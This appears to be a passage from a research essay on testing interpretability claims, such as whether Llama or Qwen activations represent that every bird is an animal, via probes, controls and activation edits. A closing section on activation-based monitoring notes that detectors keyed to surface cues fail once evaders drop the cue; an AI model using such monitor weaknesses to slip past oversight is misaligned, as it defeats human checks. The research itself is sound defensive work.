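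For example, someone might claim that in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, at the last token of a noun, a linear probe separates animals from everything else with at most 3% errors on the nouns in WordNet. If the best probe anyone can fit gets 12% of new nouns wrong, the claim is false, even if a probe succeeds in layer 20. One failed probe is not enough to reject the claim, because the claim is that some linear probe works. The failure is evidence against it when adding labels and trying other fitting methods no longer lowers the error.

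The tolerance should also be well below the error rate of the best guess made without the activation. If only 2% of the nouns named animals, a probe that always output "no" would be wrong only 2% of the time and would meet the 3% limit.

Lee and colleagues also distinguish forming a representation from using it. A probe can show that a feature is readable, but showing that the model uses it requires intervening on the activation and predicting how the output should change. Their definition covers one feature at a time. Anyone making a claim about the angle between two concepts must also state which vectors are being compared, under which inner product, and what angle would be expected by chance.

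### Six strengths of claim

Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. The table applies them to "animal".

| Level | Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | The activation carries some information about whether a word names an animal | A decoder that beats the best guess made without the activation |
| 2. Accessibility | A stated kind of decoder reads "animal" accurately | An error within the stated tolerance |
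| 3. Identification | The estimated direction is the model's own direction for "animal" | Recovery of the feature directions from activations, up to order, sign and scale |
| 4. Functional substitution | A reconstruction can replace the activation | The same behavior after the replacement |
| 5. Causal deployment | The feature affects behavior by the claimed route | Removing or adding it has the predicted effect |
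| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The account explains the computation | Correct predictions of internal and behavioral changes that nobody used to build the account |

A result at one level does not imply the result at the next. A probe may read a feature well even when several sets of directions fit the data equally well, as with "bird" and "animal" in a sparse autoencoder. A reconstruction can also preserve a model's output while changing how the model computes it.

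Results at the same level can differ greatly in strength. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which removing one neuron that detects French text raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

A claim about the cosine between two concepts' representation vectors is a level 3 claim, because it describes the directions themselves. Probe accuracy supports only claims at the first two levels, so it can't show that the cosine is right.

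### Does a model represent that every bird is an animal?

This question could mean that the activation for "robin" carries "animal", that the geometry shows which category includes the other, or that the model uses that inclusion when it reasons. A good test checks each of these separately, in one model and at one layer chosen in advance. It starts by checking whether the model identifies each example as a bird. If the model doesn't identify a kakapo as a bird, its activations for "kakapo" are weak evidence of how it represents facts it has learned.

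The usual control for correlated attributes is to include every combination of them, but that is impossible here because every bird is an animal. A study can instead fit the "animal" direction on mammals, fish and insects, then test it on birds. The two estimates then share no words, which matters because shared words could produce a right angle by themselves. The comparison group should contain things that resemble animals in one respect, such as oaks, which are alive, drones, which fly, and teddy bears, which have faces. If oaks score as high as robins, the direction probably represents "living thing".

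As with Gangloff's question direction, the activations should be taken at "robin" in questions such as "Is a robin an animal?", not averaged over texts about birds. The direction should be estimated by a regression on "animal" together with "alive", "flies" and the other labeled attributes, because a plain difference of means would mix them. If the direction changes greatly whenever another attribute is added to the regression, the claim fails at level 3, even if a probe still predicts "animal" accurately.

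Keeping birds out of the fitting also prevents what *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) calls lexical memorization. A classifier trained on the pairs dog–animal, cat–animal and cow–animal may learn only that "animal" is a typical broader term, and then accept any pair that ends in "animal". If the readout works on the training animals but not on birds, it has probably learned a list of names. Even if it makes no errors on 200 birds, its true error rate could still be about 1.5%.

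Similarity is harder to rule out than memorization. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024) uses a similarity measure based on people's judgments of which of three objects is the odd one out. On this measure, a bee is closer to "bird" (0.92) than a penguin is (0.82). A direction for "bird" that ranks bees above penguins therefore reflects resemblance to birds rather than membership in the category.

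The next table lists four further comparisons.

| Comparison | False conclusion it rules out | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Random concepts: unrelated words in lists of the same size | The angle reflects meaning, when any list would give it | Random lists give the same angle |
| Shuffled parents: "robin" paired with "vehicle" or another equally broad category | The readout links robins to animals, when it only tells specific words from general ones | Shuffling hardly lowers the accuracy |
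| Word statistics: the same estimator applied to word counts or co-occurrence | The activations contain structure beyond the vocabulary of the texts | Word statistics do as well, and nothing is left after subtracting what they predict |
| Reversed relation: "every animal is a bird" | The geometry shows inclusion, when it only shows closeness | The reversed relation scores as high |

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, show why shuffled parents matter. They trained a probe to sort word pairs into four relations and an unrelated group, then tested it on words absent from its training data. At the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B, it recognized 75% of the pairs whose second word was more general and 84% of those whose second word was more specific. Both figures are far above the 20% expected from guessing, but a probe could get many of these pairs right by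 detecting which word is broader, without detecting whether the two are related.

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* ruled out that shortcut by shuffling parents within the same subject area and level of the hierarchy. Accuracy in the four models fell from 0.74–0.84 to below 0.02. But most shuffled parents are very unlike the child, so the test also needs unrelated concepts that are as close to the child as its real parent is.

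If word statistics did as well as the activations, that would count only against the claim that the activations hold something more than those statistics. Geometry that comes from co-occurrence, as in Nava and Wyart's experiments, may still be useful to the model.

Reversing the relation for one pair proves little, because the order would be right half the time by chance. Distinguishing a true rate of 60% from chance takes about 200 independent pairs, and pairs that share a concept are not independent. Gangloff had 520 pairs but only 97 structures. The interval for the order test in the smallest DeepSeek model, 0.47 to 0.65, is about as wide as 120 independent pairs would give. Any test of whether geometry shows inclusion should therefore use many pairs besides "bird" and "animal".

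### Testing whether the model uses the relation

Rodriguez and colleagues tested reasoning with invented properties so that four models could not rely on memorized facts. For example, they asked whether robins are "daxable" given that birds are. Between 79% and 90% of the answers followed the taxonomy. The models were also more likely to extend a property to similar things, with rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.68 on the odd-one-out measure. The parts of the activation that controlled the answers reflected both taxonomy and similarity.

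A model may also extend properties too freely. Rodriguez and colleagues checked for this by giving the two categories different properties, and the models correctly answered "no" in 83% to 98% of cases. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) describes a related control for models trained on invented words. The experimenters give each of six entities outside the target's category its own property, and measure how much probability the model assigns to these properties for the target. In the bird example, the claim would be weaker if the model extended a property from "vehicle" to "robin" as readily as from "animal".

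The last step is to edit the activation. Changing "robin" from a bird to a fish should leave "animal" in place, while changing it to a tree should replace "animal" with "plant". *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* reports such edits for places. Moving Tokyo from Japan to China should keep it in Asia, but moving it to France should put it in Europe. In Llama 3.1 8B, the continent changed in 63% of the cases where it should have changed and stayed the same in 85% of the cases where it should have stayed.

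Both numbers are necessary, because an edit too weak to do anything passes the second test. A simpler method based on average activations kept the continent in 86% to 87% of cases on that test, but changed it in only 35% on the first. Edits also need a comparison with random directions of the same length, which changed the direct parent in 0.14% of cases, against 56% for the fitted directions.

Removing a concept is the most informative edit for testing which of two concepts includes the other. Removing "animal" from "robin" should also make "bird" unlikely, but removing "bird" should leave "animal" likely. If the two removals have the same effect, the model may be relying on closeness alone.

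A failed edit is harder to interpret than a successful one. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, the fitted directions identified the correct parent 80% of the time, but edits along them worked only 12% of the time. This result counts against the fitted directions, but the model may still use the relation in some other way, such as through directions that the method missed.

### When most features have no name

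Nobody has a full list of a language model's features, so Shi and colleagues add a residual to the sum of listed features to represent the rest. The readout for "animal" then also includes the probe's response to the residual.

A researcher can't compute how much unlisted features interfere with a readout, but can measure the readout's total error. If a probe for "animal" makes 200 mistakes on 10,000 new texts, its error rate on such texts is 2%, give or take 0.3 percentage points. That figure already includes the interference, because unlisted features were active in those texts too. The same reasoning applies to the comparison of penguins with bees and to the measured effect of an edit on named answers.

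A claim about the angle between two named concepts is less secure. If texts about birds often mention gardens and no one has labeled "garden", the estimated "bird" vector will include part of the "garden" vector, and adding more texts of the same kind will not remove it. Repeating the measurement on field guides, recipes and cartoons helps, because an unlabeled concept would have to appear alongside birds in all of them to cause the same error.

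Claims about the whole structure depend on features that nobody has listed. Such claims include that "fish" is the nearest concept to "bird", that a lattice of 100 attributes is the model's own, and that a layer has no feature for some property. If a layer stored a million features and a researcher had named 100 at random, the named feature closest to a given feature would be its true nearest neighbor in only about 1 in 10,000 cases.

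Sparse autoencoders do not yet supply the missing list. Shi and colleagues describe a study of a chess model in which the board's properties were known in advance. On a measure of how well each property was detected, the best autoencoders' latents scored 0.48 and linear probes scored 0.98. A failed linear probe does not show that a feature is absent, either. Lee and colleagues cite work in which a nonlinear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes.

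A broad claim is still possible if it is limited to a stated list of concepts. For example, a researcher could draw parent–child pairs at random from WordNet and estimate how often a model's geometry places them in the correct order. The result would describe how the model arranges WordNet's categories, which may differ from the categories the model uses.

### Whether monitoring needs all this

Detection doesn't have to meet all of these standards. An alarm for when a model helps with fraud, for example, needs only level 2. It can work even if its direction is not the model's own, the directions for other concepts lie at odd angles to it, and the model never uses that direction.

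In the chess study, for example, probes on a network with random weights scored 0.89 at telling whether a player could still castle, because this depends partly on how many moves have passed and shows in the game's notation. The score is almost no evidence that the network represents castling, but the same probe could be a fair detector for ordinary games.

The reply is right about angles and identification, but a claim about detection still has to state a location, a tolerance and a distribution. If one text in 10,000 is a real case and the detector flags 1% of the rest, there will be about 100 false alarms for every real case. The test texts also have to resemble the texts the detector will be used on, including those from people trying to evade it, because a detector that relies on a surface cue fails once someone learns to leave the cue out.

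Near misses are therefore as useful for testing an alarm as they are in the bird test. Texts about S₃, which is not abelian, scored higher on Gangloff's concept vector for "abelian group" than texts about the integers, which are an abelian group. A fraud detector built the same way might respond to the topic of fraud rather than the act. Its tests should include cases where a model explains how to recognize a fake invoice and cases where it writes one.
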